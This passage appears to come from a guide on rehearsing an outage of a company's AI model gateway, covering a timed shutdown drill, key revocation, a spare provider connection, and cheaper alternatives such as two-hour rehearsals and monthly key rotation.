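On the chosen day, someone outside the technical team phones the on-call administrator at 6 a.m. and reads out a mock warning. The administrator has to find every application that uses the gateway, block the gateway and revoke a test key, while a colleague times each step. The gateway then stays off until 5 p.m. The firm passes if staff can still take orders and answer customers, even if more slowly. It should agree beforehand on what would end the test early, such as a customer order that nobody can process by hand.

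The first attempt will probably go badly. Perhaps the administrator needs 50 minutes to find the right login, and then discovers that a twelfth application, which reads invoices and which nobody had listed, also uses the gateway. The sales staff may manage well enough by searching for contracts themselves, while the support team falls half a day behind.

The firm could then build a direct connection to one model provider for the support team's application and keep its key disabled until someone needs it. A second gateway would be a poor substitute if it used the same libraries as the first. The spare connection needs testing, since the provider may retire the model it uses.

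A whole day offline is expensive, and a firm that can't afford one can rehearse for two hours with only the support team. The shorter rehearsal will miss problems that take longer to appear, such as a nightly job that fails because its key no longer works. Replacing one live key every month costs less, catches some of these problems, and gives administrators practice at the step that has to be fastest in a real attack.
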